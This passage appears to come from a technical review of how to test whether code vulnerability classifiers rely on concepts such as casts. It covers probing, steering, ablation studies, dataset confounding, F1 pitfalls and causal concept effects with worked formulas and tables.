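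Steering adds α*v*, a multiple of a direction *v*, to the activations while the network runs. For very small α, the change in the logit per unit of α is the concept sensitivity that TCAV uses, but steering usually uses a larger α.

If steering changes the output, the later layers are sensitive to changes along *v*. However, real code may never produce such changes, and *v* may contain confounders, as a CAV can. A random vector of the same length is a useful control, because a large enough change in almost any direction will alter some of the classifier's decisions.

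When a model writes text or code, it runs once for every new token, so corrections to its activations can accumulate. Yu and colleagues found that adding the same correction at every step worked less well and could make the output less meaningful. They instead reduced the correction with each new token and applied it only when a probe detected a risk of vulnerable code. They report that this raised the share of secure programs from Qwen2.5-Coder-7B by 8.9%. The model's later layers therefore respond to these corrections, but Yu and colleagues used them for writing code rather than classifying it.

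### Heads with accurate probes and heads with large effects

In *Interpreting and Steering for Safe and Correct Code Generation* (August 2026), Yan and Yao compared probe accuracy with causal effect in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a general language model. They collected 9,342 pairs of safe and vulnerable Python programs that the model had written. The pairs covered five types of weakness, and the static analysis tool CodeQL supplied the labels.

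For each of the model's 1,024 attention heads and each type of weakness, Yan and Yao trained a linear probe to tell safe programs from vulnerable ones. They then took the 256 heads with the most accurate probes and set their outputs to zero, one head at a time. Using the same safe program and the same vulnerable one each time, they calculated how much more probable the safe program was per token under the model. They measured a head's effect as the change in this value when the head's output was set to zero.

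The accuracy of a head's probe was almost unrelated to the head's causal effect. The Spearman correlation, which compares two rankings and ranges from −1 to 1, was between −0.072 and 0.023 for the five types of weakness. For each type, the head with the largest effect was not among the 60 heads with the most accurate probes.

Because Yan and Yao tested only the quarter of heads with the highest probe accuracy, these correlations may understate the relation across the whole network. Similarly, height may barely predict success among professional basketball players, even though it greatly helps people become professionals. The 768 untested heads may also include some with larger effects. The probe ranking may be unreliable too. No head reached 65% accuracy for path traversal (CWE-22), while 960 of the 1,024 did for improper certificate validation (CWE-295). If the accuracies of the top 256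 heads are close together, small random errors will largely decide their order.

Yan and Yao then steered the model towards safe code. They used the same kind of direction, from the average vulnerable program to the average safe one, either at the heads with the best probes or at those with the largest causal effects. The table gives the share of generated programs that CodeQL flagged as vulnerable:

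| Weakness | No steering | Heads chosen by probe | Heads chosen by causal effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path traversal (CWE-22) | 32.9% | 34.3% | 27.1% |
| Cross-site scripting (CWE-79) | 54.9% | 52.9% | 17.6% |
| Code injection (CWE-94) | 51.0% | 45.1% | 33.3% |
| Certificate validation (CWE-295) | 5.9% | 9.8% | 7.8% |
| Unsafe deserialization (CWE-502) | 64.7% | 23.5% | 19.6% |

On average, steering lowered the share by 21 percentage points at causally chosen heads and by 9 at heads chosen by probe. But steering at the causally chosen heads also did more damage to the programs. For path traversal, the share of programs that did what the task required fell from 72.9% to 54.3% with these heads, but rose to 77.1% with heads chosen by probe. Yan and Yao's joint score for safety and correctness averaged 42.2 over the five weaknesses for both methods, compared with 32.3 without steering. They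 got better results by adding a second direction for correctness at its own set of heads.

The comparison isn't fully controlled, because Yan and Yao used the test questions to choose the number of heads and the strength of the push separately for each method and type of weakness. For cross-site scripting, the push was twice as strong at the causally chosen heads. Most types of weakness also had only 51 test questions, so each question accounts for about 2 percentage points.

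The study shows why a probe is a poor guide to which parts of a network affect its output. But it concerns code generation, and the attention heads that steer a model towards writing safe code may not be the ones that decide whether existing code is vulnerable. The probes also distinguished safe code from vulnerable code, rather than detecting a narrower concept such as a cast.

### What ablating a detector shows

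In *Dissecting the Black Box* (May 2026), Al Atiiq, Zhou and Gehrmann used Gemma-2-2b, a small general language model with 26 layers, to classify existing C and C++ functions, 236 vulnerable and 236 safe. They then removed parts of the network and retested it on functions it had originally labelled correctly, so accuracy started at 100% and could only fall.

| Component removed | Vulnerable functions still correct | Safe functions still correct |
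|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Layer 6 (mean ablation) | 27.7% | 94.6% |
| Layer 7 (mean ablation) | 19.3% | 63.1% |
| Layer 10 (mean ablation) | 19.3% | 96.9% |
| Layer 11 (mean ablation) | 6.0% | 64.9% |
| 20 neurons in layer 7 (zeroed) | 50.6% | 94.1% |
| Head L0-H2 (zeroed) | 61.5% | 95.1% |

These percentages and the overall accuracies imply that the test covered about 83 vulnerable and 222 safe functions. If those were all the functions the model had labelled correctly, it had labelled most functions "safe", recognising 94% of the safe ones but finding only 35% of the vulnerable ones.

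Without layer 11, the model detected only about 5 of the 83 vulnerable functions and stopped classifying about 78 of the 222 safe ones correctly. If it now called those 78 vulnerable, it flagged 35% of the safe functions and 6% of the vulnerable ones. This looks more like a network that can no longer do the task than one that has lost a vulnerability detector.

The result for the 20 neurons is more specific, because they make up less than 0.2% of the layer and removing them left most answers on safe functions intact. Al Atiiq and colleagues chose the neurons whose average activation was highest for vulnerable functions relative to safe ones. Their table has no result for removing 20 randomly chosen neurons, which would show how much of the drop depends on which neurons are removed.

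Al Atiiq and colleagues conclude that the model relies mainly on "safety detectors", attention heads that respond to safe patterns such as bounds checks, and flags a function when these heads don't respond. They base this on how strongly each head concentrates its attention on a few tokens. The five heads that differed most between safe and vulnerable functions all concentrated more on the safe ones. But a head divides its attention among all the tokens it can attend to, so its attention may also be more spread out in longer functions. If the vulnerable functions in this dataset were longer, as they were in Melo and colleagues' data, length could explain part of the difference.

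If, as claimed, the model flags code when a safety detector is inactive, then zeroing a detector should leave vulnerable functions flagged and add some safe ones. Zeroing head L0-H2, one of the five supposed detectors, had mainly the opposite effect. The model stopped flagging about 32 of the 83 vulnerable functions and changed its answer on only about 11 of the 222 safe ones. On balance, the head seems to contribute to "vulnerable" verdicts.

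This does not refute the claim for the other four heads. Zeroing is also an imperfect way to silence a head, because a head that isn't focused on any particular token still outputs a mixture of information from many tokens. Replacing the head's output with its average output over vulnerable functions would be a fairer test. But Al Atiiq and colleagues are inconsistent, saying in one place that the model defaults to "vulnerable" when it detects no safety patterns, and in another that its default is "neutral or safe". Their ablations fit the second statement better.

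They also shifted the activations of vulnerable functions using the average activations of safe ones. This changed fewer than 20% of the verdicts in the first ten layers, but more than 45% at layer 14. Changing verdicts from safe to vulnerable required a stronger shift, which again suggests that the model leans towards "safe". However, the averages reflect every difference between the two groups, not just safety checks.

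None of these experiments tests a named concept. Layer 11 carries information about grammar, names, length, and the question the model has to answer, and mean ablation removes all of it at once. A large drop would occur whether the model relies on bounds checks, function length, or something else. To test whether the model relies on bounds checks, one would erase only their direction at layer 11 and compare the result with that of erasing random directions.

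### Teaching a network the concepts

A network can also be trained on named concepts from the start. ConceptCoder, from Rahman and colleagues, trains a language model to recognise seven concepts in C code, such as null checks and memory releases, and to detect vulnerabilities at the same time. On weaknesses related to the concepts, it raised the average F1 score of nine models from 66.32 with ordinary training to 72.15. On a broader dataset with 134 types of weakness, it raised the average from 55.11 to 58.52. Models that improved more at recognising the concepts also tended to improve more at detecting vulnerabilities.

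This shows that training on concepts helps, but not that the models use those concepts to make their decisions. The extra task could improve a model in other ways, such as by making it use the structure of each statement. Rahman and colleagues also trained the models on concepts they considered irrelevant to vulnerabilities, such as loop headers and constant assignments. These models still achieved about three quarters of the improvement on both datasets, so most of the gain does not require the seven concepts.

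The models also remained sensitive to irrelevant details. Rahman and colleagues renamed variables and inserted unused function calls, using names that had appeared only in the opposite class during training. F1 scores fell to between 13 and 39 with ConceptCoder and between 6 and 30 with ordinary training, so the concepts made the models more robust to these changes.

In the version of ConceptCoder that Rahman and colleagues used for vulnerabilities, the final classifier takes the model's concept predictions as input. A researcher can therefore test directly whether the classifier relies on a concept by overwriting the "null check" prediction for one statement, leaving the other predictions unchanged, and checking whether the verdict changes.

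## How can vulnerability datasets make an irrelevant concept look influential?

TCAV, erasure and steering all get a concept's direction from examples. In the two-activation network from the first section, every example with a cast also lacked the zero check, so casts seemed to influence a classifier that ignores them. A weaker association between casts and the missing check has the same effect, because the direction for casts still contains part of the direction for "vulnerable".

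### How the label gets into a CAV

Suppose a method's activations at one layer are

*a* = *C* · *u* + *Y* · *w* + noise

*C* is 1 if the method contains a cast and 0 if not, and *Y* is 1 if the method is vulnerable and 0 if it is safe. A cast adds the vector *u* to the activations, and a flaw adds the vector *w*, which is at right angles to *u*. The noise differs from method to method but averages to zero in every group.

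The simplest CAV is the mean activation of the methods with a cast minus the mean of the others. With a cast, the mean is *u* + P(*Y* = 1 | *C* = 1) · *w*, where P(*Y* = 1 | *C* = 1) is the share of these methods that are vulnerable. Without a cast, it is P(*Y* = 1 | *C* = 0) · *w*. The difference is

*u* + [P(*Y* = 1 | *C* = 1) − P(*Y* = 1 | *C* = 0)] · *w*

and scaling it to length 1 gives the CAV.

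If 80% of the methods with a cast are vulnerable but only 20% of those without one are, the difference is *u* + 0.6*w*. If *u* and *w* both have length 1, the CAV has a component of 0.86 along *u* and 0.51 along *w*. Suppose the network's logit is 4(*w* · *a*) − 2, which depends only on *w*. Its gradient is 4*w*, so the concept sensitivity is 4 × 0.51, or about 2.1, for every method, and the TCAV score is 1. Yet adding a cast to a method only adds *u* to its activations, which leaves the logit unchanged. If the two shares were swapped, the score would be 0, and casts would seem to make the network rate methods as safer.

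The score does not measure how strong the association is. With shares of 51% and 49%, the sensitivity is only 0.08, but the score is still 1 given enough examples.

Training a linear classifier instead of subtracting the means reduces the error but doesn't remove it. Linear discriminant analysis, for example, gives less weight to directions in which methods of the same group differ widely. Each group contains both vulnerable and safe methods, which adds a variance of 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 along *w*. If the noise has variance *s*² in every direction, the component along *w* shrinks from 0.6 to 0.6*s*² / (*s*² + 0.16), while the component along *u* stays at 1. The component along *w* is then 0.37 for *s* = 0.5 and 0.035 for *s* = 0.1. It is always positive, so the TCAV score remains 1.

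The comparison set also matters. TCAV usually fills it with random inputs, so its share of vulnerable functions depends on the dataset. *Evaluating line-level localization ability of learning-based code vulnerability detection models* (Pintore, Piras and colleagues, 2026) gives the sizes of two common datasets of C and C++ functions. About 46% of the functions in Devign are labeled vulnerable, but only 6% of those in BigVul are. If 80% of the concept examples are vulnerable, the component along *w* is 0.34 with random functions from Devign and 0.74 with random functions from BigVul.

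### What balancing removes and what it leaves

The bias disappears if both example sets contain the same share of vulnerable methods, because the bracket in the formula is then 0. For example, with 100 methods per set, the set of methods that contain a cast and the set of methods that don't could each have 50 vulnerable and 50 safe methods. Shares other than half also work, as long as they are the same in both sets.

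Chance still leaves a small component along *w*. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5 in each direction, the difference between two means of 100 methods has a standard deviation of 0.5 × √(2/100), or about 0.07. The sensitivity is then typically about 0.3 instead of 2.1, and its sign is random. Each run therefore gives a TCAV score of 0 or 1 with equal probability. If the number of vulnerable methods is left to chance, the standard deviation rises to 0.1, even when half of all methods are vulnerable.

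Repeating the test does not always reveal that an effect is pure chance, because the usual procedure keeps the same concept examples and redraws only the comparison examples. Suppose the concept examples' average lies one standard deviation (0.05) too far along *w*. The average of the new comparison examples exceeds it in only 16% of runs, so the mean score is 0.84, which easily passes a t-test with 500 runs. About a third of all concept sets are off by at least this much in either direction. Redrawing both sets for every run brings the mean back towards 0.5, provided there are enough methods to draw from.

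Balancing the label does not balance other properties. If methods with a cast are longer on average, the CAV also contains the direction for length, in proportion to the difference in average length. A classifier that relies on length will then seem to rely on casts.

Wrong labels weaken the approach further. Suppose half the methods in each set are labeled "vulnerable", and that label is correct for 90% of the labeled methods with a cast but 50% of those without one. If all the "safe" labels are correct, the share of methods that are actually vulnerable still differs between the sets by 0.5 × (0.9 − 0.5) = 0.2.

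Some concepts make balancing impossible. A method that correctly checks its divisor against zero cannot have the corresponding divide-by-zero flaw, so one of the four groups, vulnerable methods with the concept, is empty. Only methods with a different flaw could fill that group, and the comparison set would then need the same mix of flaws.

### Templates and names in synthetic code

In Juliet, casts can be associated with divide-by-zero flaws without causing them. A template that stores a decimal division in an `int` needs the cast with or without a zero check, so a set with equal numbers of its flawed and repaired methods would be balanced for casts. The association appears when the safe methods come from other CWE categories, as they apparently did for the CuBERT classifiers. Templates that divide whole numbers need no cast in either version, so before computing a CAV for casts, it is worth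 using a parser to count the casts in the flawed and repaired versions of the divide-by-zero files.

Names can reveal the label even more directly. Risse and Böhme (2023), in *Uncovering the Limits of Machine Learning for Automatic Vulnerability Detection*, found comments containing the word "bad" above vulnerable functions in VulDeePecker, a dataset that draws partly on artificial test cases. They replaced these and similar tokens with random ones before training. Otherwise, a classifier could have labeled such functions correctly from the comment alone.

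How much such shortcuts contribute to a classifier's success is hard to see from its accuracy. Suneja, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *Probing Model Signal-Awareness via Prediction-Preserving Input Minimization*, therefore tested whether correct alarms survive the removal of the flaw:

1. Take a vulnerable function that the network flags.
2. Delete parts of it with delta debugging, a method that programmers use to shrink inputs that crash a program. Keep a deletion only if the rest still compiles, contains no new flaw, and is still flagged.
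3. Stop when no single token can go without breaking one of these conditions.
4. Check whether the remaining snippet still contains the original flaw, mainly with the static analyzer Infer.

Recall is the share of vulnerable functions that the network flags. Signal-aware recall counts only those whose final snippet still contains the flaw. The table gives both values in percent for three kinds of network:

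| Test data | Convolutional network | Recurrent network | Graph network |
|---|---|---|---|
| s-bAbI (generated programs with buffer overflows) | 95.4 → 58.4 | 95.9 → 59.6 | 99.7 → 62.7 |
| Juliet (C and C++) | 99.9 → 77.0 | 98.6 → 76.0 | 99.9 → 76.8 |
| Functions from GitHub projects | 54.9 → 46.2 | 61.8 → 52.4 | 69.8 → 60.8 |

The graph network flagged nearly every vulnerable function in Juliet, but for 23% of them it also flagged a snippet without the flaw. In one Juliet example, a loop copies 11 characters into a buffer that holds 10. The convolutional network still flagged the final snippet, in which the loop was empty and nothing was copied.

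The Juliet function in this example is called `bad`. Suneja and colleagues replaced all function and variable names with neutral ones for the convolutional and recurrent networks, but not for the graph network. The graph network could therefore have learned the label from names like `bad`, unless they had already removed them. The other two networks got almost the same results without the original names, so names cannot be the only shortcut.

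The flaw also survived or disappeared in nearly the same functions for all three networks, with an overlap of 96.9% in Juliet. Suneja and colleagues conclude that all three learned the same peculiarities of the dataset. Another possible explanation is that the shortened code had to compile. If a network flags almost any piece of a Juliet function, that requirement largely determines where the deletions stop, and the result will be similar for every network. Consistent with this, the average deletion was 38.8% to 38.9% of the code for all three. If this explanation is right, some snippets contain the flaw only because the compiler needed those lines, and the networks rely on flaws even less than the table suggests.

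However, an alarm about a stripped-down snippet is weaker evidence than an alarm about normal code, because the network's training data contained no such snippets. A network that flags code unless it finds a safety check would also keep flagging the code after the flaw is gone. The measure does not identify which property the network uses instead of the flaw.

Training can reduce the problem. In *Data-Driven and SE-assisted AI Model Signal-Awareness Enhancement and Introspection*, Suneja, Zhuang and colleagues (2021) supplemented the training data with simplified programs that still contained the flaw. They also tried ordering the training examples by code complexity. These techniques improved signal awareness by a factor of up to 4.8.

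### Length, projects, labels and copies in real code

Datasets from real projects have regularities too, even without templates. Many contain functions from before and after a security fix, and fixes usually add code. The patched function was longer in 87.5% of the pairs that Cichoń and Dmitruk collected. Calling the shorter function vulnerable was therefore more accurate than any of their probes, which reached at most 83% over all pairs.

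Their probes used more than length, as the results for pairs of nearly equal length showed. But their median accuracy was only 55% on 125 pairs in which the patch had removed code. The direction that such a probe learns for "vulnerable" is therefore partly a direction for "lacks the kind of code that patches add". A concept that often appears in added code, such as an `if` statement, would be confounded with that direction. Length and complexity are common code metrics, which *REVA* (Lbath and Amini, 2026) lists among the irrelevant features that detectors can exploit.

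Programmers on the same project share habits, names and libraries, so a probe can also learn to recognize projects with many vulnerable functions. Testing the probe on projects absent from its training data shows how much this contributes to its accuracy. Lbath and Amini ran this test on a probe trained on the activations of large language models, which were given each function and information about its surroundings. Accuracy fell by only 1.3 to 2.7 percentage points, so project style explains little of this probe's success, perhaps because its training data included a safe version of every vulnerable function. Project style could matter more for a CAV whose concept examples come mostly from one project.

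Labels in real datasets are often wrong. Risse and Böhme checked 100 functions labeled vulnerable in Devign. They found a flaw in 68 and none in 23, and could not decide about the other 9 within ten minutes each. Pintore and colleagues cite earlier work that found these labels to be 24% accurate. The two checks must have differed in their samples or in what they accepted as a vulnerability. A set of 50 methods labeled vulnerable may therefore contain far fewer real flaws.

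If copies of a function appear in both the training and test examples of a probe, the probe can classify the test copies correctly without having learned the concept. Copies also make a set look larger than it is. If the 100 examples in each set are 10 copies each of 10 functions, the chance component along *w* in the calculation above has a standard deviation of 0.22 instead of 0.07.

In 2024, Ding and colleagues published PrimeVul to address these faults. According to Pintore and colleagues, it combines several earlier datasets with measures against duplicates and wrong labels, and its test functions are newer than its training functions. Ding and colleagues left out Devign after finding that many of its code changes were unrelated to security.

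Early results on PrimeVul were poor. According to Cichoń and Dmitruk, models with 7 billion parameters reached F1 scores of 18 to 21 out of 100 after training on the task. They classified both functions correctly in only 1.6% to 3.0% of pairs and labeled both safe in 84% to 88%. In 2026, Lbath and Amini's probe classified 60.0% of PrimeVul's test functions correctly, where guessing gives 50%, and got both functions right in 22.3% of pairs. The low scores suggest that shortcuts had inflated earlier results, but they also reflect a harder task. Some functions cannot be classified without seeing the code that calls them.

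### Training against one shortcut at a time

Risse and Böhme tested whether classifiers can unlearn irrelevant features. They trained six transformers, including CodeBERT, and edited the test functions in 11 ways that left the flaws unchanged, such as renaming a function or inserting a comment. Accuracy on Devign fell by 0.025 on average, and F1 on VulDeePecker fell by 0.043. When they applied the same edit to the training data, the models recovered 69% of the loss on Devign and 66% on VulDeePecker.

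This improvement did not carry over to other edits. When the training and test data had different edits, the reported additional average decreases were 30% and 78%, apparently relative to the original loss. The models had learned to cope with a particular edit rather than to ignore irrelevant features in general. However, the average losses are small, so most verdicts did not depend on these edits.

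Risse and Böhme also tested the models on VulnPatchPairs, their dataset that pairs every vulnerable function in Devign with its patched version. On average, models trained on Devign were worse than guessing at telling the two versions apart. This means that security patches mostly leave unchanged the features these models use to classify functions in Devign.

### Do the flawed lines drive the verdict?

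A different approach is to ask which lines contribute most to an alarm. Pintore and colleagues give each line *l* of a function a relevance *r*(*l*) between 0 and 1, and set *g*(*l*) to 1 for flawed lines and 0 for all others. Their measure, detection alignment, is

DA = Σ min(*r*(*l*), *g*(*l*)) / Σ max(*r*(*l*), *g*(*l*))

where both sums run over all lines. It is 1 if the flawed lines have full relevance and the others have none. A missed vulnerability counts as 0. They calculated relevance in four ways, two from attention and two by tracing the output back to the input tokens.

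On BigVul, two of the classifiers had F1 scores of 0.91 and 0.93, but their detection alignment was only 0.08 to 0.12. Pintore and colleagues conclude that the classifiers raise alarms mostly because of lines that don't contain the flaw.

For a 20-line function with two flawed lines, random relevances that average 0.5 on flawed and unflawed lines alike would give a detection alignment of roughly (2 × 0.5) / (2 + 18 × 0.5) = 0.09. The classifiers' alignment is therefore about what chance would give if a tenth of the lines in BigVul's vulnerable functions are flawed, and better than chance if the share is much smaller. About 40% of the functions were also too long for the classifiers' input limit, so some flaws may have been in the part that was cut off.

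Relevance is only an estimate of what a line contributes. Attention shows where a network collects information, but it doesn't show whether changing a line would change the output. The low alignment therefore fits the other evidence of shortcuts, but would not by itself establish that the network relies on irrelevant lines.

A CodeBERT classifier trained on Devign correctly flagged a function in which `strcpy` could overflow a buffer, but gave high relevance to a line with `memcpy`, another function that copies memory. Pintore and colleagues suspect that the classifier learned a shortcut, associating `memcpy` with vulnerability, because `memcpy` appears in 766 of Devign's 10,018 vulnerable samples and `strcpy` in only 36. But these counts don't establish an association because they leave out the safe functions. If `memcpy` also appears in about 8% of those, its presence carries no information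 about the label.

### Scores that follow the flag rate

Confounding can also affect the F1 score researchers use to judge a classifier. Suppose a classifier flags each function with probability *p*, whatever the code contains. On a set with equal numbers of vulnerable and safe functions, half of the functions it flags are vulnerable, and it finds a share *p* of all the vulnerable ones. Its F1 score is therefore 2*p* / (1 + 2*p*), which is 0.50 when it flags half of all functions and 0.67 when it flags everything.

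Cichoń and Dmitruk found that real scores behave much like this. They tested seven language models on six sets of pairs, which gives 42 combinations. The rank correlation between F1 and the share of pairs in which a model flagged both functions was 0.86. Between F1 and the share of pairs it got entirely right, the correlation was only 0.16, with a 95% interval that includes zero. Three of the models illustrate the difference on the researchers' own set:

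| Model | Both functions flagged | Both verdicts right | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 82% | 11% | 0.67 |
| Grok 4.3 | 53% | 25% | 0.67 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 41% | 10% | 0.52 |

GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.3 have the same F1 score, although Grok classified more than twice as many pairs correctly. GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-Coder classified about the same number of pairs correctly, but their F1 scores differ widely.

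A change in F1 is poor evidence that a concept helps a classifier find flaws. If half the functions in a dataset are vulnerable, a classifier that flags a random half of all functions has an F1 of about 0.50. If adding a comment to every function made it flag all of them, F1 would rise to 0.67, but the classifier still couldn't tell vulnerable functions from safe ones. Counting separately how many vulnerable and how many safe functions the classifier labels differently after the change avoids this mistake.

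Of the 68 models in the wider study, 64 gave both functions of a pair the same verdict more often than they would have if the verdicts were independent. Cichoń and Dmitruk infer that the verdicts depend on the text the two functions share. This text includes most of the names, the style, and any casts that the patch did not change, so many irrelevant concepts could affect the verdicts.

### Building better example sets

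Matching example sets on known properties is hard. *Calibrated concept profiles* (Wilam, 2026) used generated Python code to find which neurons of OpenCoder-1.5B, a small language model for code, respond to each of 188 constructs, such as the `for` loop. One set of prompts contained the construct, and the other used the same word elsewhere, such as in a comment or a string. The generator drew names, nesting, length and nearby statements at the rates found in 253,398 Python files and recorded every choice.

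The same nearby statements were also supposed to appear about equally often in the two sets, with frequencies differing by no more than 15 percentage points. All eight constructs to which this requirement applied exceeded the limit, with largest differences ranging from 19 to 68 points. Correcting the imbalance changed the `for` results by 2.95 times the difference between two independent draws of the prompts, and the `with` results by 5.50 times that difference.

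This error was visible in the recorded choices, but a control with shuffled labels could not catch it, and neither could the random concept in the CuBERT study. All 31 constructs in the shuffled-label control gave far stronger results with the real labels than with the shuffled ones, even though the sets for some constructs contained different nearby statements.

Wilam also reweighted the prompts to reflect different proportions of names, lengths and other properties. This shifted the results by a median of 2.34 times the difference between draws. A result about a concept therefore applies to the mixture of code in the examples and may not hold for a project with a different mixture.

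For a vulnerability classifier, these findings suggest the following procedure:

1. Remove copies and near copies, then sort the methods into four groups by concept and label.
2. Draw equal numbers from the four groups, matched on length, project and, in synthetic data, template.
3. Compare the two example sets on other properties that a parser can count, such as loops or library calls, and publish the differences.
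4. Redraw both sets for every run, and test the probe on projects or templates that it was not trained on.

Pairs of vulnerable and patched functions make the second step easier. If both versions contain the cast, both go into the concept set, and if neither does, both go into the comparison set. Each set is then half vulnerable, if the labels are correct. Pairs in which the patch adds or removes the cast must be left out of both sets.

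The angle between the CAV for casts and a CAV for the label shows whether the balancing worked. In the example with shares of 80% and 20% and equally large groups, the CAV for casts points along *u* + 0.6*w* and the CAV for the label along *w* + 0.6*u*. Their cosine is 0.88, although *u* and *w* are at right angles. With balanced sets, the cosine should be close to 0. If it stays clearly above 0, either the sets still differ in some unmatched property or the network itself represents a cast partly as a sign of a flaw, which is the reliance the test is meant to find.

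## Does adding or removing the concept in the code change the decision?

Editing the code measures the code-level effect directly, because the classifier runs on the same method with and without the concept. Both versions come from the same project, use the same names and contain the same flaw, so none of these properties can explain a difference between its decisions. Matching two sets of examples removes only the differences that someone thought to measure.

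### Seeing a concept and setting it

Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, gave the average result of such edits its name. They defined the causal concept effect for image classifiers, but the formula also fits code:

CaCE = E[*f*(*x*) | do(*C* = 1)] − E[*f*(*x*) | do(*C* = 0)]

Here *f*(*x*) is the classifier's output for method *x*, and E is the average over all methods. *C* is 1 if the method contains the concept and 0 if not. The do-operator, from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, means setting the concept to the stated value and leaving everything else unchanged. So do(*C* = 1) means adding a cast to every method that lacks one, and do(*C* = 0) means removing the casts from every method that has them. Without the do, E[*f*(*x*) | *C* = 1] is the average output over methods that already contained a cast, which may differ from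 other methods in many ways.

If the output is a verdict, with 1 for "vulnerable" and 0 for "safe", the two averages are flag rates. Suppose a classifier flags methods at these rates:

| | Zero check missing | Zero check present |
|---|---|---|
| No cast | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Cast | 0.85 | 0.25 |

If the zero check is the only confounder, the causal effect of a cast is 0.05, because the cast raises the flag rate by that much in both columns. Now suppose that 80% of the methods with a cast lack the zero check, but only 20% of the others do. The overall flag rates are

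- with a cast: 0.8 × 0.85 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.73
- without a cast: 0.2 × 0.80 + 0.8 × 0.20 = 0.32

The observed difference is 0.41, about eight times the causal effect. The remaining 0.36 comes from the zero check. The proportion of methods missing the check is 0.6 higher among methods with a cast, and a missing check raises the flag rate by 0.6, which gives 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. Confounding can also give the observed difference the opposite sign from the causal effect. If a cast lowered the flag rate by 0.05 in both columns, methods with a cast would still have a flag rate 0.31 higher than the rest.

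Someone who can't edit the code can still find the 0.05 by comparing methods within each column. The standard formula for this is the backdoor adjustment:

P(flag | do(*C* = *c*)) = Σ P(flag | *C* = *c*, *Z* = *z*) P(*Z* = *z*)

*Z* is the confounder, here the zero check, and the sum runs over its values. If half of all methods lack the check, the formula gives 0.5 × 0.85 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.55 with a cast and 0.50 without one. *CauSec* (Khan, Rodriguez-Cardenas and colleagues, 2026) gives two conditions for the adjustment. *Z* must block every non-causal link between the concept and the output, and it must not include anything that the concept affects. The first condition is hard to meet for code, because the effect of any unrecorded confounder stays in the estimate. Goyal and colleagues rejected the adjustment for images for the same reason.

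Editing the code lets researchers compare a classifier's decisions on two versions of the same method, one with the concept and one without. Medical researchers have to compare different patients, because a patient can't both take a drug and not take it.

### Networks whose true effect is known

To compare measures of a concept's influence, Goyal and colleagues generated pictures of a single bar and trained networks to tell horizontal bars from vertical ones. The concept was the bar's colour, red or green. In some training sets, nearly all horizontal bars were red and nearly all vertical ones green, so a network could learn to use the colour. They then recoloured the bar in each test picture without changing its position or width, and averaged the change in the network's output. This average is the network's true causal concept effect.

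Most real pictures are harder to edit, so Goyal and colleagues also built an estimator. They trained a generator, a network that produces a picture from a class, a concept and a list of random numbers. Keeping the class and the random numbers fixed and switching the concept gives two pictures that should differ only in colour. The estimate is the average difference between the classifier's outputs for such pairs. The observed difference in the table is the difference in average output between red and green bars, without any editing:

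| Red among horizontal / vertical bars | True effect | Generator's estimate | Observed difference | TCAV score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% / 40% | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.21 | 0.76 |
| 99% / 50% | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.69 | 0.96 |
| 98% / 2% | 0.47 | 0.49 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| 99% / 1% | 0.58 | 0.59 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The first network does not use colour. But 60% of the horizontal bars and 40% of the vertical ones are red, so even a perfect classifier has an observed difference of about 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2.

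The TCAV scores are on a different scale from the true effects, so their sizes can't be compared directly. The scores rank the networks in this table in nearly the right order, but they misrank another network. That network's training data had 90% red horizontal bars and 10% red vertical ones, yet it learned to ignore colour, and its true effect was 0. Its TCAV score was 1.0, higher than that of the network with a true effect of 0.47.

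The generator was also accurate on photographs of bathrooms and showers into which Goyal and colleagues had pasted an object, estimating effects of 0.15 and 0.65 when the true effects were 0.13 and 0.69. However, a second version of the estimator, which starts from a real picture and generates its counterpart, gave only 0.04 for the bars when the true effect was 0.39. A generator learns from the same data as the classifier, so it can pick up the same confounding. Goyal and colleagues therefore recommend testing the generator on a concept that can't have an effect. When they randomly assigned a meaningless label to pictures of digits, the estimated effect was 0.003.

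Code needs no generator for a concept like a cast, because a short program can make the edit exactly.

### Edits that change only the concept

Adding the redundant cast from the first section, `int parts = (int) in.nextInt();`, changes neither the behaviour of `share` nor its correct label. If the classifier's verdict changes, the added text caused the change, and the verdict is wrong for one of the two versions.

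A cast from `double` to `int` is different. This version of `share` reads a decimal number:

```java
static double share(Scanner in, int total) {
    double parts = in.nextDouble();
    return total / parts;
}
```

Because `parts` is a `double`, the division can't throw an exception. Changing the last line to `return total / (int) parts;` makes it integer division, which throws an exception when the input is 0 or a fraction like 0.5, which the cast truncates to 0. The edit has created a divide-by-zero flaw, so a classifier that flags only the new version is right. Averaging results across edits that create a flaw and edits that don't would mix correct reactions to the flaw with reactions to the token.

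Removing a cast is often harder than adding one. For example, `int parts = (int) in.nextDouble();` doesn't compile without the cast. `Double.valueOf(in.nextDouble()).intValue()` does the same conversion but adds two method calls. If only additions are possible, the measured effect applies to methods that had no cast, while the causal concept effect averages over all methods.

Hooda, Christodorescu and colleagues (2024) list three requirements for such an edit in *Do Large Code Models Understand Programming Concepts?*. Its effect on the correct answer must be predictable, the edited code must be valid and resemble code that people write, and the edit should change only the intended property. They checked the first requirement by running every edited program against its test cases. Where there are no tests, one can compile both versions and compare the instructions in the compiled files. If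 the instructions are identical, the behaviour is the same. Successful compilation isn't enough, since an edit that can change behaviour, such as adding the cast in `total / (int) parts`, also compiles.

Nobody can fully meet the third requirement. Hooda and colleagues point out that a program has infinitely many properties, because joining any two with "and" or "or" makes another. For example, adding a cast to a method without loops also makes it true that the method "contains a cast or a loop". They therefore use edits that affect as few properties as possible.

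Some concepts are difficult to change on their own. Raising a method's cyclomatic complexity from 3 to 11 takes eight new branches if each adds one point. Branches that never run keep the behaviour the same, but they make the method longer and add eight `if` tokens. A possible control is to insert eight blocks of similar length without conditions. Even then, the result applies only to dead branches, which a network may treat differently from the branches of a real algorithm. Similarly, a `catch` block can't be added without a `try`. The formula assumes that someone can set one concept without changing the others, and Goyal and colleagues note that this may fail when concepts exclude each other.

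### Placebo edits of equal length

A redundant cast adds three tokens, `(`, `int` and `)`. They make the method longer and can push the last three tokens of a long method past the classifier's input limit. They also make the code slightly unusual, since programmers rarely cast an `int` to `int`. Any of these changes could affect the classifier's decision. Bian and colleagues, for example, raised CodeBERT's score with comments alone.

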